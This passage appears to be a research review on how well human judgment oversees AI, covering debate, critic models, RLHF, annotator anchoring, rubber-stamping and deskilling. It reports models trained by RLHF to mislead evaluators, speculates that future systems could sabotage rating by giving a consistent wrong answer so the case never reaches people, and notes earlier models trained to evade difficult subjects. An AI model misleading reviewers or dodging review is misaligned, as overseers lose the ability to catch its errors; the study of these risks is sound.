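Other researchers have tried to make AI help more useful by having a critic model look for flaws in another model's output instead of giving a verdict on it. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested a critic model called CriticGPT on computer code. According to Jain and colleagues' summary of the results, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but a person working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone. When CriticGPT found more of the real problems, it also reported more that did not exist.

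A person could still be useful for rejecting the invented problems. Suppose a critic reports ten bugs in a program, of which six are real. A programmer who recognises all four false alarms saves her colleagues from investigating them. But if the critic missed a seventh real bug, she would have to find it herself, and already having a list of ten may make her less inclined to look.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. The hope is that false claims are easier to expose than to defend, so the judge can correctly answer questions she could not settle alone. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) gave the debaters a story that the human judges could not read. Judges who followed a debate answered 88% of questions about the story correctly, compared with 60% for judges who answered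 without one.

The difference is impressive, but the judges began with almost no information and the debaters gave them some. Parrish and colleagues had found in 2022 that debates did not help people answer hard reading questions, and that a second round of argument made no difference. Jain and colleagues conclude from these and similar experiments that a debate helps when the AI has information the judge lacks, and does little otherwise.

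Their own experiment fits this pattern. One of the nine assisted groups saw two AI explanations side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. These raters were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than people with no help, though the difference could easily be chance. Seeing both sides prevented over-reliance but also removed the benefit of AI help when the AI was right. The raters could search the web, so the AI debaters had no private information to reveal.

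Jain and colleagues point out two weaknesses in their version of debate. They had not trained the model to argue both sides, and the raters had to read twice as much text as those in any other group. Some may have ignored it. A better debater might help raters more, but a much better one could also be more persuasive when it is wrong.

### Training on approval

None of the explanations in the DeepMind experiments came from an AI trained on the judgments of the raters it misled. RLHF does train a model on human judgments, at least indirectly through a reward model. If contributors approve some wrong answers because they sound convincing, the training makes such answers more common.

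In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge the answers that a model gave to reading and programming questions before and after RLHF, with three to ten minutes for each. After the training, people approved more of the answers, although the model was no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming questions.

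Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code and argued that bugs had made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy for the model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments and reran it, they did not find the effect. They accepted that training on human approval can reward a model for misleading people. So the mechanism is plausible, but Wen and colleagues' figures are a poor guide to how strong it is in ordinary training.

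A developer could look for the effect in its own models by measuring how often contributors approve wrong answers from each new version. If that rate rises from one version to the next, contributors are getting worse at spotting errors, whatever the cause.

### When experts disagree with each other

Jain and colleagues expect people to remain more accurate than AI on questions about what people want, however good AI becomes, because they argue that this is true by definition. This is a good reason to keep asking people, but it does not settle whom to ask, and even specialists can give very different answers.

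In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages from people with mental health problems. The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. Each psychiatrist used the same written guide and scored every reply on eight safety and quality factors.

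The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when raters' scores rise and fall together and close to 0 when one rater's score barely predicts another's. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum acceptable level. On one factor, a related measure was below zero, meaning the psychiatrists agreed less than they would have by chance.

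The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies concerning suicide and self-harm, where a bad reply could do the most damage, and agreed most about those concerning attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Some psychiatrists consistently gave higher scores than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

In interviews, each of the three psychiatrists described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural background. If an AI responded to someone with suicidal thoughts by giving the number of a crisis line and ending the conversation, one psychiatrist might rate the reply 5 out of 5, while the other two might give it 2 because it shuts the person out. A reward model trained on the average score of 3 would learn to rate the reply as mediocre, although none of the three psychiatrists believes that.

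More raters would make the average more precise, but it would still combine different philosophies. Jafari and colleagues recommend that developers use training methods that preserve the disagreement. A developer could, for example, collect the safety-first ratings separately and decide openly how much weight to give them, since that weight cannot be determined from the psychiatrists' ratings.

Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each approach is. They also had to judge a single reply to a stranger, without the history and body language they would normally rely on. Even so, clinicians disagreed with each other before AI. Jafari and colleagues note that in trials of the standard American diagnostic manual, agreement between clinicians about the same patients ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the disorder, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

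Developers who use gold questions or reward agreement assume that a contributor who differs from the rest is probably wrong. Such checks would mostly measure which of these psychiatrists shared the philosophy of whoever wrote the answer key.

### Judging research proposals

People who steer AI research face a similar difficulty because they must choose projects before anyone knows how they will turn out. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) compared people and AI models at this task in *TASTE*. They asked ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each proposal answered a question such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests would miss.

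Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard that researcher's discussion.

Before the discussion, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above chance. After it, they agreed 49% of the time across all judgments and 68% of the time among judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence. The increase to 68% came mostly from excluding the less confident judgments, which were more than four-fifths of the total.

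Transcripts of the discussions show why people differed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can fix both problems. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and in 21% they gave different weights to importance, novelty and practicality. Most of the psychiatrists' disagreements were of this last kind.

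For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had judged with strong confidence and scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would pick the same proposal as the first researcher 77% of the time. The best AI model they tried, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

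Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score of any model was about 41%. A score below 50% does not necessarily mean that a model's judgment is worse than guessing, because random guessing on 92 pairs would score below 50% nearly half the time.

The difference between 60% and 77% is less certain than it looks, because with the same small sample each model's score could be off by about ten points in either direction. The 77% also applies only to pairs on which somebody had a strong opinion. For two proposals picked at random, these researchers could hardly predict one another's choices.

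The models failed partly for reasons a developer might be able to fix. Some changed their probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. They also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% when it could use more computation for each choice.

A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong, a discussion site, calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The reader also noted that Fable 5 had written very little before answering and apparently could not search the web. The researchers and Fable 5 might both do better with more time, and this test does not show which would improve more.

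In one variation, the models first received examples of the researchers' earlier choices. This helped some of them, but their explanations suggested they had learned shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model trained on expert judgments could likewise become good at predicting the experts' judgments without becoming better at recognising good research.

### Opinions and results

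A model gets a lower score in TASTE when its choice differs from the researchers', even if the proposal it chose would have led to the better discovery. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures how well models predict expert opinion. That would be useful to a laboratory wanting a quick substitute for its own experts, but it doesn't show whether the experts are right.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared models with human experts on eight AI research problems. In each attempt, a model or an expert chose which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and reported the results. The same agent did the coding for everyone, so differences in score came from the choice of experiments and the conclusions drawn from them. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computing on a high-end chip or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever ran out first.

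Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each problem, a more demanding standard than the average expert. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the experts. By Sherburn's measure it was 2.3 times as efficient, meaning it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score, though the true ratio could plausibly be from 1.15 to 4.4. Its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

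The two tests measure different skills, so their results do not contradict each other. In TasteVal, someone has chosen the problem, and a model that starts with a bad idea can try another after seeing the result. In TASTE, the model must choose which problem and approach are worth pursuing, with no results to learn from. As far as these tests show, people are more useful in deciding what to investigate than in planning the next experiment.

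TasteVal also raises a problem for the person who approves an AI's research plan. If the model chooses better experiments than she does, a plan that looks wrong to her may be better than the one she would have written. She could slow the work down by rejecting it, or accept it and approve something she doesn't understand. If the experiment is cheap and can do no harm, she could run it to find out which of them was right.

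### Work that nobody can mark

All the accuracy figures for people in this section depend on an answer key that someone must be able to write. Jain and colleagues used trained fact-checkers to mark the work of less experienced raters. Debate researchers give judges questions about a story that only the researchers and debaters can read. These setups imitate a future in which AI knows more than its supervisors, while researchers can still check who was right.

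Experiments that imitate an AI's advantage by withholding a story from the judge are useful for comparing forms of assistance, but they cannot establish that the best one will still work when AI is more capable than every person. A judge who hasn't read the story can follow an argument about it because she would immediately understand the missing facts. Some advanced mathematics or engineering may have no explanation that any person could follow in a reasonable time, in which case a debate could not make it clear to the judge.

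An answer key written by people also becomes misleading once the AI is better than the people who wrote it. Suppose the key is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and the AI on 99%, and their errors are unrelated. The AI would score about 94% against the key, while a person who made exactly the same mistakes as the key's writers would score 100%. Researchers would conclude that people were still ahead, and might send people cases that the AI had already got right. Jain and colleagues expect reliable answer keys to become harder to collect for this reason.

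Another limitation is that the tasks were short. Raters in the DeepMind experiments checked roughly 13 to 25 sentences an hour, in sessions of one to three hours. Checking a single claim, such as whether strawberries contain vitamin C, is very different from reviewing a project that would have taken a skilled person 27 hours, where an early mistake may matter only much later. Reviewers of long projects also have to decide which parts to inspect, which the raters never had to do.

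The experiments also used AI systems whose mistakes were not deliberate. Sending people the AI's least confident cases depends on its confidence being a fair guide to its errors. Jain and colleagues warn that future systems might deliberately sabotage the rating process. A system could hide a particular error by giving the same wrong answer every time, because no person would then receive that case. Random checks would give people some chance of catching the error, if they could recognise it.

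When results arrive quickly, developers can wait for them instead of using an answer key, as Sherburn did. Much safety research concerns how AI systems that do not yet exist will behave, and a mistake may become visible only after someone has built one. Until then, developers have to rely on the opinions of researchers like the ten in TASTE, who agreed about 53% of the time before they discussed their opinions with each other.

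## Experiments on approval without checking

A reviewer may miss an error because she lacks the knowledge to see it, or because she has the knowledge but doesn't check. Her accuracy score is the same either way. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to find people who catch some errors and let through others they could have caught.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) looked for such lapses among 36 programmers. Each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent set up to make mistakes. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed automatic checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the remaining two, the code contained *silent defects*, which broke a written requirement but passed the checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

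Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). Sixteen people fixed one of their two defects and missed the other, so at least some of those who missed a defect were able to find one, although the tasks varied a lot in difficulty. In 79% of the failures, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they failed as when they succeeded.

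Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43%), which is consistent with reading and thinking. Their typing rate was similar whether or not they caught the defect, so it would not have been a useful measure of oversight.

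In earlier interviews by the same researchers with 12 regular users of AI, some said they stopped checking because they were short of time or thought the task unimportant. Others stopped because they had seen the AI succeed repeatedly. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one explained. Stopping after repeated success can be sensible, just as a firm stops checking leases when errors become rare. It is a mistake when people take a passed check or a fluent summary as proof that the work is right.

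A visible failure may restore attention, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks differed, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Overall, participants who had already seen a visible failure in the round did no better than those who had not.

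Data from real projects are harder to interpret. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who check code from AI agents. Their approval behaviour shifted before the language of their reviews did, so someone reading the reviews for signs of boredom would notice the change late. But the shift in approvals does not by itself show rubber-stamping, because the quality of the code may also have changed.

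### Labels that move towards the model's

Developers show many contributors a model's answer and ask them to correct it, hoping this will be quicker than starting from scratch. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested the practice with 410 annotators from Prolific, who made over 7,000 annotations.

The annotators read excerpts from recorded conversations in which New Yorkers discussed vaccines and the COVID-19 pandemic. For each excerpt they chose from 20 labels, such as "not wanting to get the virus", and could apply several or none. Five people labeled each of 200 excerpts, and a label counted if at least three applied it. One group worked unaided. The other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, in one of three forms:

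1. a line of text headed "Suggested tags"
2. the same line headed "Suggested tags from AI"
3. labels already highlighted on the form

The suggestions did not save time. Unaided annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt, and those with suggestions took 66 to 79, although they also had to answer an extra question about how good the suggestions were. They were more confident in their answers and felt they understood the task better. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as everyone else, so they had not stopped reading.

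Annotators applied far more of GPT-4's labels when they could see its suggestions. Without them, the majority applied 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen, compared with 81% to 87% when the suggestions were on screen. All five annotators applied only 8% of GPT-4's labels when unaided, and 38% when the form had already highlighted them. A developer who treats agreement between raters as a sign of quality would have preferred the labels made with suggestions, although the annotators agreed largely because they had all seen the same ones.

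Developers use labels like these as an answer key to measure how accurate a model is. Schroeder and colleagues measured accuracy with the *F1 score*, which combines two quantities:

precision = share of the model's uses of a label that the key also contains

recall = share of the key's uses of the label that the model found

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a model applies a label to 40 excerpts and unaided people apply it to 20, with ten in common. Precision is 10/40, recall is 10/20 and F1 is 0.33. If people instead see the model's suggestions, accept 30 of the 40 and add five of their own, precision rises to 30/40, recall to 30/35 and F1 to 0.80. The model's answers are the same in both cases, but in the second its suggestions influenced the human labels used to score it.

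The real scores rose by similar amounts.

| Label | GPT-4's F1 against unaided people | GPT-4's F1 against people who saw its suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Mistrust or skepticism about vaccines | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Unmet community needs | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Discussion of the post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |
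| Average of all 20 labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The first row shows the largest increase, 0.56. Meta's Llama model gained about as much on average when annotators saw its suggestions instead.

The task is subjective, so the unaided labels are not necessarily right. Suggestions may remind annotators of labels they overlooked, and experts might have resisted the suggestions more. However, an answer key that GPT-4 helped to write cannot serve as an independent test of GPT-4. A developer that trained the model on such labels would be paying people to repeat the model's own suggestions. The change in labels could also mislead anyone who wanted to know what the New Yorkers thought. Unaided annotators found four excerpts in which somebody based a vaccine decision on data, while annotators with text suggestions found 19.

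### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If people check less when they trust an AI more, a better AI could lead to worse decisions. Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, gives a simple model of this. Suppose a wrong decision costs a recruiter $10, and she can always find the right answer with effort that costs her $2. She should check whenever the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds 20%. If the AI is right 75% of the time on every kind of case, she checks everything and is always right. If it improves to 85%, she stops checking and is right 85% of the time. If it improves further to 99%, she is right 99% of the time.

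To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. The applications used data on real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, and the recruiters had to identify those with mathematical ability above a threshold. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter one of three AI assistants or none, and told those with an assistant how accurate it was. Every recruiter could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The first 12 applications were for practice. These are the approximate results for the other 32, adjusted for differences between the recruiters.

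| AI assistant | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Over 99% accurate | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the weaker assistant spent over ten seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% assistant. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be. On a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, the group with the weaker assistant did better by a margin of borderline statistical significance. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", which is fair for the time spent but not for accuracy. The title is also slightly misleading. Recruiters with the 85% assistant spent about as long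 on each application as recruiters with no AI, so the weaker assistant seems to have made people work harder.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters whose assistant was 85% accurate would have scored 85% by accepting every recommendation. They overruled it about a quarter of the time and scored 74%. They objected too often and without enough skill, which is closer to the opposite of rubber-stamping.

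Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The instructions described the better assistant as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes" and the weaker one as performing "well" with "some mistakes", so recruiters may have been responding to the wording rather than the AI's quality. The experiment doesn't justify making an AI worse to keep reviewers attentive, but it does suggest that the way developers describe an AI's reliability may affect how long people spend checking it.

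### Whether people lose the skill

People who rely on AI may also become worse at working without it. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 procedures they still did without AI.

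The doctors may have lost some of their skill, but there are other explanations. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several published objections, including that the two patient groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, and that the number found per procedure did not fall significantly. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived, so the doctors may simply have been busier.

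A Norwegian trial was better designed to detect a loss of skill, and found none. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before AI and 27.2% after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was significant after adjustment for differences between patients.

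The trial can't rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp could plausibly have fallen by as much as 24% or risen by as much as 12%. The Polish study's adjusted estimate, a fall of 31%, is outside that range, but that study counted adenomas rather than all polyps above a certain size. The AI also didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it, so they may never have depended on it.

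Randomised experiments give clearer results, but only for people who are still learning or who used AI briefly. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Students who could use GPT-4 freely while practising mathematics did 48% better during practice and 17% worse in a later exam without it.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults fraction problems, with or without an AI assistant that already had the answers. After about ten minutes, they removed the assistant and gave everyone three more problems. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, with 585 people, those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems and the others solved 77%. People who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while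 those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the gap between these two groups may partly reflect existing differences between the people in them. Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, and some may have lost interest when the AI was removed.

These experiments support the worry, built into Catalini and colleagues' model, that juniors who rely on AI will not become experts. The evidence that relying on AI reduces the skills of existing experts is weaker and conflicting. The studies also measured how well people did a task themselves, whereas a contributor's job is often to find errors in an AI's work.

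### Contributors who ask an AI

Some contributors give the work of judging to a chatbot. Veselovsky and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2023, when they looked for AI-written text in summaries that crowd workers had been paid to write. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models to answer open-ended questions.

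That figure depends on people admitting they used AI, and it concerns writing, so it may be a poor guide to how often people use AI to compare two answers. A chatbot saves much less effort when the job is to click A or B, so cheating should be rarer. It is also harder to detect, because a click contains no telltale phrases.

If the same share of raters copied their judgments from one popular chatbot, though, a random panel of five would include at least one copier 87% of the time and a majority of copiers 22% of the time. Raters who only glance at a chatbot before deciding are also a problem. They are in the same position as Schroeder's annotators who were given suggestions, but the developer doesn't know it.

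### From tired reviewers to trained models

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that lapses like these could reinforce themselves. An AI agent takes many steps and asks a person to approve some of them. It produces more plans, explanations and results than anyone can read, so the person tires and starts to approve without looking. They also get less practice at the task itself, which makes them less able to spot mistakes. If the developer counts their approvals as successes and trains on them, the next version learns to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful checking even less likely.

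The approval rates used to define rubber-stamping show why this would matter for training. Suppose a developer gives the model 100 points for each approval, and an alert reviewer approves 95% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones. A right output then earns 75 points more than a wrong one on average. If the reviewer is tired and still approves 95% of right outputs but also 60% of wrong ones, the gap shrinks to 35 points. If she approves 95% of both, it disappears. Training then no longer favours right outputs, and what the model learns depends on whatever else affects approval, such as a confident tone.

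Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and the evidence for its parts is uneven.

| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| People approve errors that they could have caught | Tested: Dissanayake and colleagues found this in a laboratory |
| Approving many requests causes the lapses | Mostly reports from users |
| Long use of AI wears away the skill to check | Contested: the Polish and Norwegian studies disagree |
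| Developers train on people's approvals | Established for RLHF, less clear for approvals given to agents in everyday use |
| Training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing | Contested: one experiment found it, and a corrected rerun did not |
| Models adapt to what tired reviewers miss | Conjecture |
| The whole loop gets worse with each new version | Conjecture |

The role of tiredness is particularly uncertain. The programmers in Dissanayake's study fixed more silent defects in the second half of their session than in the first, so fatigue is unlikely to be the main reason they missed so many. But they did only six tasks, far fewer than a full day of approvals.

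One objection is that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and the person has to follow its plan while the agent carries it out. They partly accept another objection, that better tools and explanations will help, but note that explanations can lead people to trust an AI too much, as happened in the DeepMind rater study.

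The loop also depends on developers trusting approvals without checking them. Mitchell and colleagues accept that training on preferences can be part of oversight if developers audit approvals against an independent measure. For work that experts can judge, that measure could be the experts' verdict on a random sample.

### What might keep people checking

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies, including asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer, planting known errors, and rotating people between tasks. They give no effect sizes for these three, but the experiments above and one large study of annotators give some idea of how well each might work and what its drawbacks would be.

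A developer could collect annotators' own judgments first, then show them the AI's answer and record any change of mind separately. In Schroeder's study, annotators who worked without suggestions applied 40% of the model's labels, so their answers contained information that the groups with suggestions had mostly lost. They were also no slower, so independent judgments may take no extra time on short tasks.

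The method is less useful for long projects. A reviewer might have to do most of a 27-hour piece of work to decide independently what it should look like. Before opening the agent's code, she could instead write down a few results that a correct program must produce, which might be enough to catch some silent defects. Contributors can also defeat the method by entering a quick guess and waiting for the AI's answer. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems that reduce over-reliance, so companies that compete for users have a reason to leave such steps out.

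Whether planted errors make people more careful may depend on feedback. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 annotators to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The first three figures were all wrong for half of the annotators and all right for the other half, but nobody told either group whether they were right. On the next seven figures, the two groups missed errors at about the same rate.

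Dissanayake's programmers, by contrast, saw the results of their first three tasks before they began the next three. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Every participant received this feedback, so the improvement could be due to practice, but it is also consistent with people looking harder after learning that they have missed something. If that effect fades after a task or two, as the results on visible failures suggest, a developer would have to plant errors often to maintain it.

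Planted errors also measure how well people are checking, but a precise measurement takes many of them. If a reviewer catches 80% of errors, a test with 20 planted errors can easily give a figure anywhere from 62% to 98%. With 100 errors, the range is still 72% to 88%. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) considers a test with 100 faulty cases and 100 clean ones, and finds that its margin of error is about twice the size of the decline it is meant to detect. The paper suggests repeating the test or pooling results across teams. Pooling would help a company tell whether its reviewers as a group are getting worse, but not which of them had stopped checking.

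**Rotation.** Moving people between assisted and unassisted work is supposed to keep them in practice. The Polish doctors already did something like this, performing almost half of their colonoscopies in the later period (648 of 1,382) without AI. Either this unaided work failed to prevent a loss of skill or, as the Norwegian trial would suggest, there was little loss to prevent. Rotation reduces output more when the AI saves more time. The reduction would be small for Schroeder's annotators, but a programmer who goes without an agent one day a week may lose most of that day's output.

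Beck and colleagues offered half of their annotators a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, for being among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy or to the number of errors missed. However, an annotator with an average chance of winning could expect only about 8 pence from it, so this is a weak test of whether money improves accuracy. The DeepMind raters had a more generous bonus, but it did not significantly improve their overall accuracy either.

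Both schemes paid for accuracy, while Yin and colleagues' rule rewards finding errors. Paying for errors found would encourage false alarms, so the developer would need to charge contributors for those. If a contributor earns $8 for each real error and loses $1 for each false alarm, they gain on average by flagging any output with more than a one-in-nine chance of being wrong. Unless the developer planted the errors, it also has to pay for a second opinion on which flagged outputs are wrong.

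Neither money nor attention helps people who don't understand what they are checking. Beck's annotators caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Choosing better-qualified people may help more with errors like these. Among Dissanayake's programmers, those who rated themselves advanced fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

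**The effort of objecting.** Beck's annotators who had to correct any figure they marked as wrong rejected fewer figures than those who only had to mark it. They let more errors through but also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy was about the same. On most annotation screens, approval takes one click and an objection takes an explanation, which gives a hurried contributor a reason to approve. A developer could ask for a short reason for approvals as well as objections. If each reason takes 30 seconds to write and 2% of outputs are wrong, that would add 25 minutes of paid work for every error in the batch, whether or not anyone finds it.

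## AI developers' records of where human judgment enters training

Missed errors and careless approvals affect a model only where its developer relies on people's judgment. Developers' papers, product posts and incident reports show some of the points where this happens. In the best-documented cases since 2022, people have spent less effort judging individual answers and more writing the standards machines use to judge them. Each company chooses what to disclose, so a job missing from these documents may still exist.

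### From contractors to written principles

Even for InstructGPT, contractors judged only some of the answers used in training. They ranked answers to about 33,000 requests, which works out to between 198,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. The reward model then scored answers to another set of about 31,000 requests, for which Ouyang and colleagues collected no human labels. Patel calls this kind of step bootstrapping, because a model can do the choosing after an initial round of human labeling.

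The reward model was a fair substitute for the contractors. Ouyang and colleagues divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by contractors in the held-out group, compared with 72.4% for contractors in the training groups. Pairs of contractors agreed about 73% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

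Anthropic went further the same year. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels identifying harmful answers. The researchers wrote 16 principles, such as an instruction to choose the reply that a wise, ethical and polite person would be more likely to give. Training then went as follows:

1. A model already trained to be helpful answers a request designed to provoke something harmful.
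2. The model criticises its answer under a principle drawn at random, then rewrites it. It does this four times.
3. The developer trains a new model on the rewritten answers.
4. The new model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a separate model picks the better one under another randomly drawn principle.
5. The developer fits a reward model to these choices and continues as in ordinary RLHF.

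In one example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommends an app for this. After criticising that answer, it replies that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy and could get the user into legal trouble.

A model made all 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness, while people made 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness and wrote 42,496 of the harmful requests. Crowdworkers also made about 18,400 comparisons to test the finished models, and judged the models trained on AI feedback more harmless than those trained on human labels.

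That result is less impressive than it sounds because the instructions to crowdworkers had changed. When Anthropic collected its earlier human labels, it asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmless reply. They often chose evasive ones, and models trained on those labels learned to avoid difficult subjects. For the new tests, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer a reply that explained its objections over an equally harmless one that dodged the question. Crowdworkers therefore judged the older models by a standard that the earlier labelers had not been given, and Bai and colleagues suspect that this lowered the models' scores.

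### Answer keys and rubrics

The Chinese company DeepSeek relied even less on human judgment when it taught its R1 model to reason. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, describes how the company first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without human examples of reasoning. A program rewarded answers that matched a known solution, code that ran correctly and text in the required format. DeepSeek avoided reward models at this stage because a model can learn to exploit their mistakes.

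People still had to decide what counts as a match. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an evaluation grader that extracts the final answer, rounds numbers where necessary and uses algebra software to read expressions, so it can accept 0.5 when the key has ½. DeepSeek couldn't use an answer key to judge whether a reply was tactful or safe, so it brought back rewards learned from preferences in the last stage of training the released model.

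HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI researchers published in 2025, is one of the largest documented uses of rubrics. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, and that physicians wrote the rubrics for its 5,000 conversations. Developers can reuse these rubrics to grade new models without asking the physicians again.

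HealthBench is an evaluation, so developers do not necessarily train models on the physicians' criteria, but the criteria do affect what developers notice. The best models' average scores doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower, and they remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, removed people from the design of the training examples as well. They had a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's 2026 models. This version had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as intended. Petri, an automated tool that simulates situations in which a model might misbehave, scored each attempt.

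Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only roughly 2,400 examples and scored 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Meta's 2023 model Llama 2-Chat used over 1.4 million human comparisons. However, the early version had already been trained on some alignment data, and the score covers only ten kinds of misbehaviour.

| Case | Who or what judged | Number of judgments | Step | What machines took over |
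|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 contractors | Rankings for 33,000 requests | Fitting the reward model | Scoring answers to another 31,000 requests |
| Constitutional AI (2022) | Crowdworkers on helpfulness, a model on harmlessness | 135,296 by people, 182,831 by the model | Fitting the reward model | Comparing answers for harm |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | A program, later joined by reward models | One or more per attempted answer | Reinforcement learning | Grading the reasoning tasks |
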